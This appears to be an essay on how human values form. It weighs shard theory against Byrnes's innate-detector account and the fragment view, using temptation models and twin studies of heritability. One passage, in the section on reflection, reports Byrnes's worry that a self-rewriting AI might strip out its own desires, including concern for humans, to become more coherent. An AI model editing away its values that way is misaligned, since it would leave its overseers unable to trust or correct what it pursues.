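Turner concludes that genes can't directly make people afraid of death. By the same reasoning, they can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family, considering an affair, or noticing that another person has higher status. Genes help produce these concepts by helping to build the brain that learns them. Similarly, someone who writes a program to train an AI helps produce its concept of a tree, but can't say beforehand where in the network that concept will be.

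Turner's argument doesn't apply to fixed inputs. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces, and the detector to a reward. The argument also doesn't depend on the whole of Byrnes's theory. Turner notes that a cortex with some inborn structure might still have no fixed place for an idea like death. The findings about smell therefore weaken his argument less than they weaken Byrnes's division of the brain.

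Yet most people do fear death and love their families. Turner says that at least one of three things must be true:

- Genes have found a way to locate learned concepts, and AI developers could use something similar.
- Genes have found a way, but developers can't copy it.
- Genes can't directly reach most of the interesting things that people think about.

He argued for the last of these. If he is right, feelings about such things must come from simpler inborn machinery together with learning.

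One possible reply is that concepts form in predictable places relative to one another. Edges come first in the visual cortex, shapes somewhere beyond them, and people somewhere beyond shapes. Genes could then build a circuit that targets the place where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner answers that people born blind develop a very different layout of brain areas, so the circuit would target the wrong place and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. Since blind people care about others too, he infers that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important cause of caring.

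This is a good argument against one fixed location, but it leaves other possibilities open. A commenter on Turner's essay objected that the layout may change a lot without moving the part that matters. Another suggested that genes could identify a concept by examples instead of by location. For instance, a circuit might hold a few crude patterns typical of trees, present them to the mature brain, and connect itself to whichever neurons respond most strongly. Turner agreed that something like this is possible in theory but thought such schemes usually fail in practice.

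### From 4% to 30%

At first Turner put the chance that selection had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8% chance that genes access several interesting mental events. At the end of August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of a 1950s criticism of the word "innate". The biologist Konrad Lorenz had described a chick's pecking as innate, but other research traced it to movements the chick had made inside the egg. This is a reason to ask how a behaviour develops before calling it innate, but it is much weaker evidence about whether genes can locate a concept.

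In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method he had helped develop. Training on an example normally adjusts connections throughout an artificial neural network. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example, which lets researchers choose which part of the network learns a particular kind of material.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first used the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to store what it learned about the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and about 5 to 9 in the other half. A separate network that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but not 0 to 4. In a language model, they directed the learning for the word "California" to one of the many numbers that the model passes between its layers. Related words,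 including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same number, although Cloud and colleagues had not directed them there. Increasing that number made the model write about California.

This matters for Turner's argument because a narrow label determined where a much broader concept ended up. Something similar could happen in a brain. Suppose an innate face detector made one patch of cortex learn faster whenever a face was in view. That patch might come to hold much of what a person knows about other people. Its location would be predictable, so genes could connect it to a reward.

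Turner says it isn't clear that human genes do this, and experiments on artificial networks can't show whether they do. But he raised his estimate tenfold without any new evidence about the brain, which suggests that his earlier estimate was low largely because he couldn't think of a workable mechanism.

### How a feeling finds a thought

Byrnes proposes a mechanism that works even if concepts have no predictable location in the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he uses the fear of spiders to explain it.

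The response to spiders begins with a crude detector in the brainstem that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. The detector evolved because venomous spiders were dangerous, but it also responds to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. When it fires, the person becomes tense and alert, and their eyes and attention turn to the spider.

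Meanwhile, a predictor receives many signals about what the person is perceiving and thinking, which Byrnes calls its context, and learns which of them tend to be active when this reaction occurs. He places such predictors mainly in the amygdala and parts of the striatum. After enough encounters with spiders, the predictor responds to the concept of a spider, the word "spider" and the sight of a web. Its output can then trigger the reaction without the detector, so the person tenses up on hearing that a spider is behind them, or just on imagining one.

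Genes only have to specify the detector, the reaction, and a predictor with a wide range of inputs and an output that leads to the reaction. Genes can't supply the connection between the concept of a spider and the reaction, but learning can find it, so genes don't have to specify where the concept will be.

The predictor could also learn the wrong connection. For example, someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears might learn to fear her. Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen because attention shifts to the spider, replacing the daydream before the predictor learns anything. In a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic asked why the fear wouldn't attach to the dark corner where the spider was, or to a friend standing nearby. Byrnes replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so fewer things are in mind when the predictor learns than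 one might suppose.

Later experience could also help correct mistakes. An adapted version of the rule for updating reward estimates can show this, with a learning rate of 0.5 as in the mango example. The predictor now adds up a separate strength for each thing in mind, then adjusts each strength by half of the prediction error. Suppose the person meets their first spider in a basement and has both the spider and the basement in mind.

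| What happens | Predicted reaction | Innate reaction | Strength of "spider" afterwards | Strength of "basement" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Basement without a spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Basement without a spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

After the first encounter, the basement is as frightening as the spider. After four events, the spider's link to fear is six times as strong as the basement's. The predictor learns this difference only if the person goes back to the basement and the predictor learns from the innate detector. If it learned from its own output, feeling afraid in the basement would strengthen the basement's link to fear, and the mistake would persist.

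This account is a hypothesis, though Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and somewhat less so about the role of attention. Even the detector may do less than he supposes. A commenter on Turner's essay reported that psychologists have moved away from the idea that people are born afraid of spiders and towards the idea that they are born with a tendency to notice spider-like shapes. That tendency would give people more chances to learn the fear, but they would still have to learn it.

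### What each side gains

The mechanism supports much of the fragment theorists' view. A feeling can be an evolved response to a particular danger or opportunity even if the person has to learn the concept it attaches to. People in different places could develop similar feelings about similar things, despite different brains and experiences, because they have the same detectors.

But each of these feelings depends on something simple enough for a genetically specified detector to pick up. In a goose, the detector responds to almost any large object. Byrnes suggests that between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, this crude detector teaches a gosling's predictor what its mother looks like, after which the predictor stops learning. The gosling normally ends up following its mother, but it may follow a box or a boot instead. Turner accepts that imprinting works in roughly this way. He doesn't think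 it refutes him, because a gosling can see its mother, and he was talking about ideas that aren't available to the senses. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as reaching a concept "directly".

A crude detector for having many descendants is much harder to think of. Byrnes points out that genes can't specify which neurons will represent that idea, and that some people never acquire it. This adds to the historical explanation of why people don't want inclusive fitness for its own sake, because even if our ancestors had understood the concept, selection could not easily have attached a desire to it.

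Some fears may not need a detector either. One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay argues that death is obviously bad for anyone who already wants other things, just as having an arm turn into a balloon animal would be bad, though nobody thinks evolution prepared us for that. A person who loves her children and understands that dying would take her away from them has a reason to fear death even without an inborn fear of it.

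Shard theorists can therefore still hold that experience builds values from crude inborn reactions, but they have to accept that these reactions can steer different people towards much the same concepts. Kin detection may work this way. A child has to learn who its mother is, but an infant's cry or smell might be simple enough for an innate detector to recognise. A learned predictor could then connect the baby in the mother's arms with the feelings appropriate to a sibling. The surveys of siblings can't show whether such a circuit exists, because they measured feelings and family histories, not brain activity.

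## Shard theory's account of learned values, 2022

If genes can't attach feelings directly to most of what people think about, most human values need another explanation. Pope and Turner propose that each person builds up values from a few crude rewards, and that these values keep traces of the situations in which the person acquired them. Their main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), describes shard theory as a perspective on AI safety that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

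### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume the following:

1. The connections within the cortex start out more or less random. Byrnes thinks so too, and the evidence about smell that troubles his theory is also a problem here.
2. The brain learns by predicting its own inputs. For example, it may guess what is at the edge of vision before the eyes move there, and adjust itself if the guess was wrong. This needs no reward, and it gradually gives a person a model of the world. (CHAI traces this part of the theory to "predictive processing", an established idea in neuroscience.)
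3. The brain also learns from reward. Genes fix some simple reward circuits, and these strengthen the thoughts and actions that came shortly before the reward.

The last assumption raises the question of how a simple circuit could pick out the thoughts that led to the reward. David Udell, who worked on the theory and summarised it in *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests that the circuit might use a very crude method, strengthening whatever brain activity was new in the last 30 seconds. If a baby happened to kick her leg while reaching for a lollipop, this would strengthen the kick as well as the reach. But kicking doesn't help her get lollipops, so she will often kick without a reward, while reaching will usually bring one. Over many lollipops, the reach gains far more strength, and the kick survives at most as a kind of tic.

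### How a baby comes to want juice

The baby's first sip is an accident. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens what her brain was doing just before, such as moving her hand towards a coloured shape in front of her. After several sips, seeing a pouch within reach is enough to make her grab it. This is close to a reflex. She isn't planning, and if someone moves the pouch behind her, she does nothing.

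Meanwhile, she is learning to predict what she will see, and her brain comes to represent objects that are out of sight. Suppose she happens to turn round and sees a pouch behind her. The old reflex makes her grab it, and the reward strengthens both the turn and the grab. It also links turning more strongly to what was in her mind at the time, including her expectation that there was juice behind her. Next time, that expectation can make her turn round without any juice in view. Behaviours can become linked in other ways too. If crying brings a parent with a pouch, the reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing.

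When she is older, she can imagine several plans and predict how each will turn out. By now she has a collection of learned influences that grew from rewards for juice, which Pope and Turner call a juice shard. The shard makes her more likely to carry out a plan if she expects it to end in juice, and perhaps less likely to carry out one that doesn't. They call this "bidding" for plans. If she also has a shard that grew from time with her father, a plan to fetch the juice and drink it on his lap will get bids from both shards and may beat a plan that serves only one.

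"Bidding" is a metaphor, since a shard is a brain circuit that affects what a person does and has no wishes of its own. Some neuroscientists think that a lamprey, a parasitic fish, chooses between actions in a similar way. Different regions of its brain send signals for fleeing, feeding or mating to a central area, and the strongest signal controls the muscles. Pope and Turner extend this picture from movements to plans, and to an animal that learns most of what it bids for.

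### Wanting juice and wanting reward

The juice shard bids for juice, and reward isn't part of the plan. As in Turner's example of pizza with friends, past rewards strengthened thoughts about ordinary things, here pouches and kitchens, not thoughts about reward. When the child compares two plans, she predicts where the juice will end up under each. Drinking it will bring reward, but reward affects her choice only through the habits that earlier rewards formed.

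Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would refuse to have an electrode stimulate their reward circuits directly. A person judges the offer with the shards she already has. She imagines a life attached to the machine, without friends, work or juice, and the shards concerned with those bid against it. She has never used the electrode, so no shard has formed around it. If she tried it once, the reward would strengthen the thoughts that led her to try it, and the next offer would be harder to refuse.

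Udell gives the same explanation for why people avoid heroin, but adds that they foresee the reward strengthening a craving that would leave little room for anything else they care about. They therefore avoid the first dose while their other values still guide their choices.

These examples count against the idea that people seek reward above everything else, but they don't show that values consist of shards. A woman who loves her children and expects heroin to make her neglect them has a good reason to refuse it, whether or not her love consists of shards. An agent with a single fixed utility function would also try to prevent changes to what it wants. Turner also admits that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself, which suggests that many people do have something like a pleasure shard. Under shard theory, that shard would favor the electrode, and a person would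 refuse it only if other shards outweighed that one.

### Strangers, authority and the sweets aisle

The theory's more distinctive claim is that people will feel a value most strongly in situations that resemble those where they learned it. Pope and Turner think this explains several familiar oddities.

Shard theory can explain why people readily help a stranger who is suffering in front of them but do little for strangers far away, even when helping them would be just as easy. Most of the rewards for helping come from people nearby who smile, calm down or say thank you. If shards grew from these rewards, people should respond much more to someone they can see than to a statistic. The fragment view can also explain this, because our ancestors could help only the people around them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to find people whose early rewards for helping came from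 a distance, for instance through letters, and see whether they care more than others do about strangers they can't see.

Pope and Turner also discuss Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to another person. Fewer volunteers obeyed when the victim was in the same room or when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. In shard theory, a nearby authority activates habits of deference and a nearby victim activates concern for others, so moving either person changes the balance between the two.

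Such explanations can seem too easy, since one could invent a shard for anything people do. Turner replies that the theory does rule things out. It ties obedience to the settings in which people have learned to obey, so a man in a lab coat should produce it, but Turner would be surprised if ordinary people became especially obedient around chihuahuas. This is a fair reply to the objection. But Milgram's results were already famous when Pope and Turner explained them, and few rival theories would predict obedience to chihuahuas either.

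Pope and Turner give the example of a shopper who goes out of her way to avoid the supermarket's sweets aisle. They say that someone who maximises expected utility over things like sweets eaten, free time and health would decide whether to buy sweets and have no reason to avoid walking past them. In shard theory, seeing the sweets would fully activate the shopper's sweets shard. Her health shards are active while she plans her route, so she chooses one that keeps the sweets out of view.

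Udell gives a larger example of the same behaviour, in which a student avoids a lasting change in himself rather than the shopper's few difficult minutes. The student dislikes his own egoism, and he turns down the most prestigious law school that accepted him because he expects it to reward that egoism and make it stronger. He does this even though the high salary would have helped him with many of his other goals.

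Context could also explain why many people are more patient about money when both payments are far off. They would take $500 today over $505 in a month, but $505 in thirteen months over $500 in twelve, even though both choices offer $5 more for waiting an extra month. On Pope and Turner's account, money available today activates shards that money a year away does not.

### What the theory leaves out

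Pope and Turner admit that they can't yet explain several important parts of human life. One is moral reasoning. Someone who has only ever enjoyed eating meat may give it up after reading an argument about farming. If values grow only through reward, it isn't clear what weakened her desire for meat. Another is imitation, because children take up their parents' tastes and manners without a separate reward for each. Pope and Turner also lack a good account of learned rewards, such as praise or money, which seem to train people even though genes can't specify them. Finally, they acknowledge a pigeon experiment whose result counts against their theory.

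Udell adds that people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. A man may realise at forty that a decision he made at twenty was bad, and change his ways without anything unpleasant happening to him. A crude reward circuit can't detect his new insight, so according to the theory its output shouldn't change. Udell wonders whether people can influence their own learning by choosing what to dwell on, but he calls this underexplained. In a later discussion he also considered denying that people can uproot a value by reflection alone.

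Byrnes's learned predictors might fill some of these gaps. A predictor that has learned which thoughts precede an innate reaction can respond to a new thought immediately, so an argument about farming could make the thought of meat unpleasant by connecting it to the thought of an animal in pain. This would give the reward system more access to people's thoughts than Pope and Turner's story of the baby requires. One of the shard theorists accepted that predictors score thoughts this way, but pointed out that genes still can't select a thought by its content and can act only on the predictor's summary.

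### A choice of snack that depends on hunger

Pope and Turner's examples aren't enough to show that people don't have utility functions, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman has two shards that affect what she eats. A craving for sugar bids 4 for candy and 1 for fruit. A concern for her health bids 0 for candy and 3 for fruit. Each bid is weighted by how active its shard is, which depends on whether she is hungry.

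| Shard | Bid for candy | Bid for fruit | Weight when sated | Weight when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Health | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

When she is sated, the totals are

candy: 0.2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 0.8

fruit: 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.2

so she eats the fruit. When she is hungry, they are

candy: 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4

fruit: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5

and she eats the candy. Her bids for each snack are the same in both cases, and only the weights have changed.

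No fixed ranking of the two snacks fits both choices, because whichever snack ranks higher, she once chose the other. A ranking of snacks together with states does fit, as long as it puts fruit when sated above candy when sated, and candy when hungry above fruit when hungry. The totals above would work as a utility function over these four combinations. Such preferences are consistent, like those of someone who takes an umbrella in the rain and leaves it at home in the sun.

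So if someone's choices change with context, that refutes the claim that she has a utility function over a particular list of outcomes, but she could still have one over a different list. Turner himself points out that the theorems about consistent choice don't determine whether an outcome is a snack, a state of the world or the whole history of the universe.

The ranking of snack-and-state pairs can fail to describe the woman's choices if she plans ahead. Suppose she packs a snack in the morning, when she is sated, to eat in the afternoon, when she will be hungry. The morning weights favour fruit, so she packs fruit and leaves the candy at home. If a colleague offers her candy in the afternoon, she takes it. Both decisions were about what she would eat while hungry, but in the morning she acted as if fruit-when-hungry were better than candy-when-hungry, and in the afternoon as if it were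 worse. The shopper who avoids the sweets aisle presents the same difficulty.

### Avoiding temptation with a utility function

Economists had already found a utility function that fits even this. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) opens with the example of a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu. If she can't, she may resist it, but resisting is unpleasant. Their model accounts for this by giving her preferences over menus as well as meals.

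They give each option two numbers. One, u, is how much she would value the option if it were the only one available. The other, v, is how much it tempts her. Faced with a menu, she chooses the option with the highest total, u + v. If x is the option she chooses and y is the most tempting one on the menu, the menu is worth

U = u(x) − [v(y) − v(x)]

The part in brackets is the cost of self-control. It is zero if she gives in to the strongest temptation. Otherwise, it grows with the difference between what tempts her most and what she chooses.

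The formula can be applied to the sweets aisle, again with invented numbers. Fruit has a u of 3 and a v of 0. Candy has a u of 0, and its v is 2 when temptation is mild and 5 when it is strong.

| What is in view | Mild temptation | Strong temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit only | 3 | 3 |
| Fruit and candy | 1 (she buys fruit) | 0 (she buys candy) |
| Candy only | 0 | 0 |

On the mild day she would resist the candy, but seeing it would still leave her 2 units worse off. On the strong day she would give in. In both cases she does better if the candy is out of view, so she has a reason to avoid the aisle. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that her preferences, which include a wish to avoid temptation, don't change between the morning and lunchtime.

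*Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) later applied the approach to choices like the one between $500 and $505. It offers a consistent model of the reversals that had led other economists to conclude that people's preferences change over time.

Pope and Turner are therefore right that a utility function over sweets, free time and health can't explain why a shopper avoids the sweets aisle. But her behaviour doesn't show that she lacks a utility function, because one that also covers temptation explains it well.

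This may be too easy, because if an outcome can include anything, some utility function will fit any behaviour, just as a reward of 1 for whatever a person does will make her look rational. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this by ruling some behaviour out. In their model, only the most tempting option matters, so if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined must be no better than the first and no worse than the second. The model therefore excludes a shopper who can cope with a display of chocolate or a display of crisps, but finds that both together wear her down and would rather face either one alone. Gul and Pesendorfer regard such cases as possible but exclude them to keep the model simple. A later paper, *Temptation Driven Preferences*, reports that some natural responses to temptation are surprisingly hard to explain unless people are uncertain how tempted they will be.

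We might learn more about shards from this kind of case than from the aisle. If each tempting sight strengthened a craving, then under shard theory we would expect some shoppers to resist one display but not two. But shard theory is about how the brain produces choices, while a utility function describes the pattern of those choices, so both could apply to the same person. Udell goes further, regarding shards as what a utility function looks like in a creature with a limited brain. No one's brain could hold a full ranking of possible worlds, but a few shards could each represent one part of it. If the compromise between shards were perfect, the person would behave much like someone maximising a blend of them, but if it were poor, she might alternate between avoiding bars and drinking heavily.

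The choice of description still matters to anyone who wants to act on another person's behalf. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their model with the economist Robert Strotz's older approach, in which a person has different preferences at different times. In Strotz's approach, removing the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self, so the person is not clearly better off, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's model she clearly is. Shard theory resembles Strotz's approach, since hiding the sweets would serve one shard and frustrate another. Some behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, so an observer who saw only what the shopper did could not tell whether hiding the sweets would help her or just favour one shard over another.

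### Why people can't list their values

Pope and Turner think nobody can write down most of their values, because a value that depends on context has little effect until something activates it. If values were a set of fixed desires, people should be able to list most of them. Being asked to list one's values is itself a context, which may bring up family, honesty and health, along with a wish to impress the person asking. It probably won't bring up the irritation someone feels when a stranger stands too close, or what she would do for a frightened child.

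People can learn more about their values by imagining particular situations. On this view, vividly imagining a frightened child gives the brain some of the same inputs that a real child would, so the relevant shards respond. This may be why thought experiments are useful in ethics. They would reveal values that direct questions don't, although only for the situations somebody thought to imagine.

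The list would also be very long, because shard theorists use the word "value" so broadly. Turner gives his own reluctance to take a COVID test as an example. He had once tested positive and realised he would have to isolate alone, which left him with a narrow inclination not to test. He counts this as a small value. Byrnes would call it an aversion, and thinks "desires" or "preferences" would be a better name for most of what shard theory describes. Turner concedes that the broad definition has a real drawback.

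The difference affects what it would mean to specify human values. Most people would want a machine to act on the values they endorse on reflection, such as the woman's wish to give up dessert, rather than on every inclination they have picked up, such as a dislike of medical tests. Shard theory therefore has to explain how reflection affects shards.

### What reflection might do to shards

Udell suggests that reflection is a kind of negotiation between shards. Conflicting shards waste effort, so a person may look for one rule she can follow whichever of them is active. The rule has to give each shard roughly what it bids for in the situations where that shard is active. Outside those situations, no shard influences what the rule requires. Udell thinks this resembles moral philosophy, in which people test general principles against their intuitions about particular cases and have yet to find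 a principle that fits all those intuitions.

This is a problem for the hope that reflection will make people's values converge. Suppose two brothers have each learned to keep promises, but only from cases where the other person was alive. One concludes that promises bind forever, and the other that they lapse when the other person dies. Both rules fit everything the brothers have experienced, and they first conflict when their mother dies and the brothers must decide whether to keep a promise they made to her. The shards they started with don't determine which brother is right.

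Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI safety, thinks reflection would go much further than negotiation. In *Value Formation* (2022), he describes an agent that starts with many simple habits and later gains a general ability to plan. Giving the planner a single goal from the start would work badly, because the agent could no longer use the knowledge in its habits, which it can't yet put into words. (Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about why selection didn't replace our old rewards with a desire for fitness.) So at first the habits direct the planner. Pain makes someone think only about how to stop it, fear turns her mind away from certain plans, and a sudden threat makes her step back whatever her plans.

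But a planner can also study the habits. Ruthenis describes how it might notice when each one becomes active, test it on imaginary situations and work out what it tends to achieve. Someone who feels alarmed by crunching noises near her camp at night may realise that the alarm protects her from ambush. She can then pursue safety from ambush as a goal, for instance by not camping next to a noisy waterfall, which the alarm alone would never have suggested. If she studies this goal in the same way, she may arrive at "avoid death". She may then combine that with other goals, such as making her loved ones happy and gathering resources for her tribe, into a general concern for human prosperity. Ruthenis expects the process to continue, at the limit, until one overall goal remains.

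He gives several reasons for expecting this. A single goal is quicker to consult than a long list of habits with exceptions, and it gives guidance in situations the habits don't cover. It also prevents a person from working against herself. The woman with the snacks, for example, might pay a colleague ten pence in the morning to swap her candy for fruit, then pay ten pence in the afternoon to swap back. She would end the day with the candy she started with and twenty pence less.

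Byrnes has a related worry that doesn't require all the shards to merge. Many people would erase their taste for junk food or their cruelty if they could. An AI that could rewrite itself might likewise remove some of its desires to become more coherent, possibly including any concern it had for humans. The same could happen to a person with enough control over her own mind. One reader of the theory said he would probably keep a handful of ambitions and throw out nearly everything else.

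Turner disagreed with Ruthenis about what controls reflection, and saw no reason why shards would lose control to the planner. If a person's concern for others helps to choose her plans, it will also help to choose what she does about her own values, and it won't bid for a plan to remove itself. He also doubted that reflection would end in a single overall goal. Udell, in the discussion of his overview, asked why people still have a complex balance of values if one shard usually absorbs the rest.

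The disagreement depends largely on what planning is. Ruthenis treats it as a general method that is separate from any particular value and can be used to examine the shards from outside. Turner thinks planning probably grew out of the shards and consists largely of abilities they share. If he is right, nothing outside the shards can examine them, but they could still suppress one another. The shopper's concern for her health already keeps her sweets shard away from sweets, and with better tools it might remove the shard altogether.

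Udell's appeal to the balance of values in people today is weaker than it looks, because people have very little power to edit themselves. One commenter replied that how people would behave if they understood and controlled their own minds much better is a further question. The commenter thought such people might end up with only one part of their values, but didn't expect it. Turner's argument from bids is stronger, but bidding protects a shard only if the shard is active when the decision is made. When someone plans her future alone, a shard that would have bid against the plan in company may not be active.

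One commenter suggested to Byrnes that the right rewards could also guide reflection, because the way shards interact develops through the same learning as the shards themselves. Byrnes agrees that the same kind of learning probably produces both, but thinks it would be harder to give the right rewards for thoughts about one's own desires than for thoughts about things in plain view.

### Shard theory and the fragment view

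The two accounts are closer than their slogans suggest, because shard theory also gives evolution a role. When a reader asked about that role, Turner endorsed the reader's summary that human values come from a simple, general learning algorithm and a number of evolved nudges, which guide it towards things like friendship and away from disgusting things. Humans share many of these nudges with other mammals. On this summary, our values differ from a chimpanzee's mostly because we learn more and live differently. Turner rejects the idea that genes determine a large part of our values in complicated detail.

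| Question | Fragment view | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do people pursue inclusive fitness itself? | No | No |
| Where do inborn rewards come from? | Natural selection | Natural selection |
| How much of the content of values do genes fix? | A good deal, including drives towards allies, status and truth | Little beyond crude rewards and a way of learning |
| What form do adult values take? | Many separate desires, some of them sensitive to the setting | Learned influences that are strongest in familiar settings |
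| Why do two people value different things? | Mainly because similar drives meet different circumstances | Mainly because they had different rewards in different contexts |
| What should someone study to specify values? | Evolved drives and the environments that shaped them | How people learn, what they have experienced and what they do in many contexts |

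## Evidence from people and animals

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He argued that if everyone starts with the same few crude rewards, people's values should differ mainly because their experiences do. But twin studies link a good part of these differences to genes, even differences in abstract political, religious and moral values. Miller concluded that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate, and that it is wrong about how the cortex starts out.

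### Twin studies of values

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. Twins offer a way to estimate it, because identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should be due to their genes. The simplest estimate is

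heritability = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

In *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011) asked twins with an average age of 24 to rank two lists of 18 values by importance. Their genetic analysis used 93 pairs of identical twins and 50 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins.

| Value | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Estimated heritability (95% interval) |
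|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.37 | 0.22 | 36% (19–51%) |
| Achievement | 0.45 | 0.19 | 43% (26–57%) |
| Self-direction | 0.53 | 0.32 | 53% (37–65%) |
| Maturity | 0.44 | 0.09 | 42% (24–56%) |
| Helping others | 0.68 | 0.06 | 63% (49–73%) |
| Security | 0.47 | 0.18 | 46% (29–60%) |
| Conformity | 0.43 | 0.20 | 42% (25–57%) |

For enjoyment, the formula gives 2 × (0.37 − 0.22) = 0.30, or 30%, which is close to the 36% that Schermer and colleagues got from a fuller model. For helping others it gives 124%, which is impossible, since genes can't account for more than 100% of the differences. With so few twins, the correlations may be inaccurate. Or some genes may have an effect only in combinations, which identical twins always share but fraternal twins often don't.

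Other studies disagree about particular values. Schermer and colleagues report that a study of twins raised apart found that valuing achievement at work was 56% heritable, while their own earlier survey found no genetic effect on achievement. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but leaving out the nonsignificant ones probably makes values look more heritable than they are. Still, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies, and growing up in the same family generally mattered less than genes.

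Studies of moral attitudes also find them heritable, with one exception. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, Timothy Bates surveyed 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. He estimated a heritability of 58% for impartial commitment to everyone's well-being and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Zakharin and Bates (2022) analysed two samples totalling 2,020 people and found that two broad groups of moral concerns, about individuals and about the group, were both heritable. An earlier study had found little evidence of this. Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory that study tested, writes on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* that he reviewed a draft of the study and objected to its measurements.

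### From twins to DNA

Researchers have also looked for the genes directly, on a large scale for personality but not yet for values. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba et al., 2026) combined 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people, and found 1,260 genetic variants associated with traits such as agreeableness and openness to experience. Common variants explained only 4.8–9.3% of the differences in people's scores, or 9.3–13.3% among questionnaires of typical reliability. Twin and family studies put the heritability of the same traits at 30–50%, according to an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified*.

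Nobody is sure how to explain this gap. Studies of common variants miss the effects of rare ones. Byrnes, in *Heritability*, thinks that for personality the main reason is that genes act in combination, which would also fit the low correlation between fraternal twins on helping others. But the older estimates may be too high. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* shows that traits parents pass on by teaching or example can produce the same pattern of family resemblance as genetic inheritance. To separate the two, researchers need data on relatives who grew up apart, or special assumptions.

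Some direct evidence links DNA to values. Psychologists often arrange values in a circle, with compatible values such as conformity and security side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, gave each participant a score by adding up their genetic variants associated with neuroticism. The link between this score and the importance people gave to each value rose and fell smoothly around the circle. Genes that affect how easily people worry therefore seem to affect what they value too.

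### Why a learned value can be heritable

These findings show that genes affect values, which shard theory doesn't deny. One of its authors replied to Miller that he would have guessed genes explain about half of the differences in a typical trait, including values. He thought the theory didn't predict a particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

Heritability concerns why people differ in a trait, not why they have it at all. Genes ensure that nearly everyone grows two feet, but the number of feet a person has is barely heritable, because most people with fewer than two have lost one through accident or illness. Similarly, if everybody were born with the same liking for sugar, its heritability would be zero. The fragment view is mostly about drives that all humans share, which twin studies can't detect.

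A trait can also be heritable without being inborn. Turner's example is mathematical skill, which seems to be heritable even though our ancestors had no algebra for selection to act on. He suggests that genes affect how well certain areas of the cortex learn, or how their neurons first connect, and that people happen to use those areas for mathematics.

The rule for updating reward estimates shows how the same could be true of values. Suppose two children go to the same parties and both learn at a rate of 0.5, but because of a genetic difference, company gives one a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.4. After one party, their estimates of how rewarding parties are will be 0.5 and 0.2, and after three, 0.875 and 0.35. Both children learned to like parties entirely from experience, but the whole difference between them is genetic.

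That difference grew from 0.3 to 0.525 as the children gained experience, which helps answer another of Miller's arguments. Heritability tends to rise with age, at least for intelligence, but Miller argues that it should fall if genes only set up the brain and experience then takes over. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising, because people need time to discover the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. For example, a child with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian politics can't adopt them before hearing of them.

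Miller also attacked the argument that genes can't attach feelings to learned concepts because they can't locate those concepts in the brain. He said the same reasoning would imply that genes couldn't build a spine or a retina. The comparison fails because building a spine doesn't require finding something that each individual has learned and stored in a different place. Miller's stronger point is that our inability to imagine how genes do something is weak evidence that they can't, as the rise in Turner's own estimate suggests.

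### The missing influence of parents

Twin studies raise a harder problem for shard theory. Parents provide much of a small child's comfort and praise, so if rewards build values, we might expect children in the same home to develop similar values for reasons other than genetics.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, looked for such an effect in Germany. They described people with various aims, such as helping others or being in charge, and asked 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 how much they resembled each one. They also asked the twins' parents. Children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, and Kandler and colleagues found no evidence that parents influenced them in any other way. The largest source of differences was environmental influences that members of a family don't share.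 (In studies like this, that category also includes errors of measurement.)

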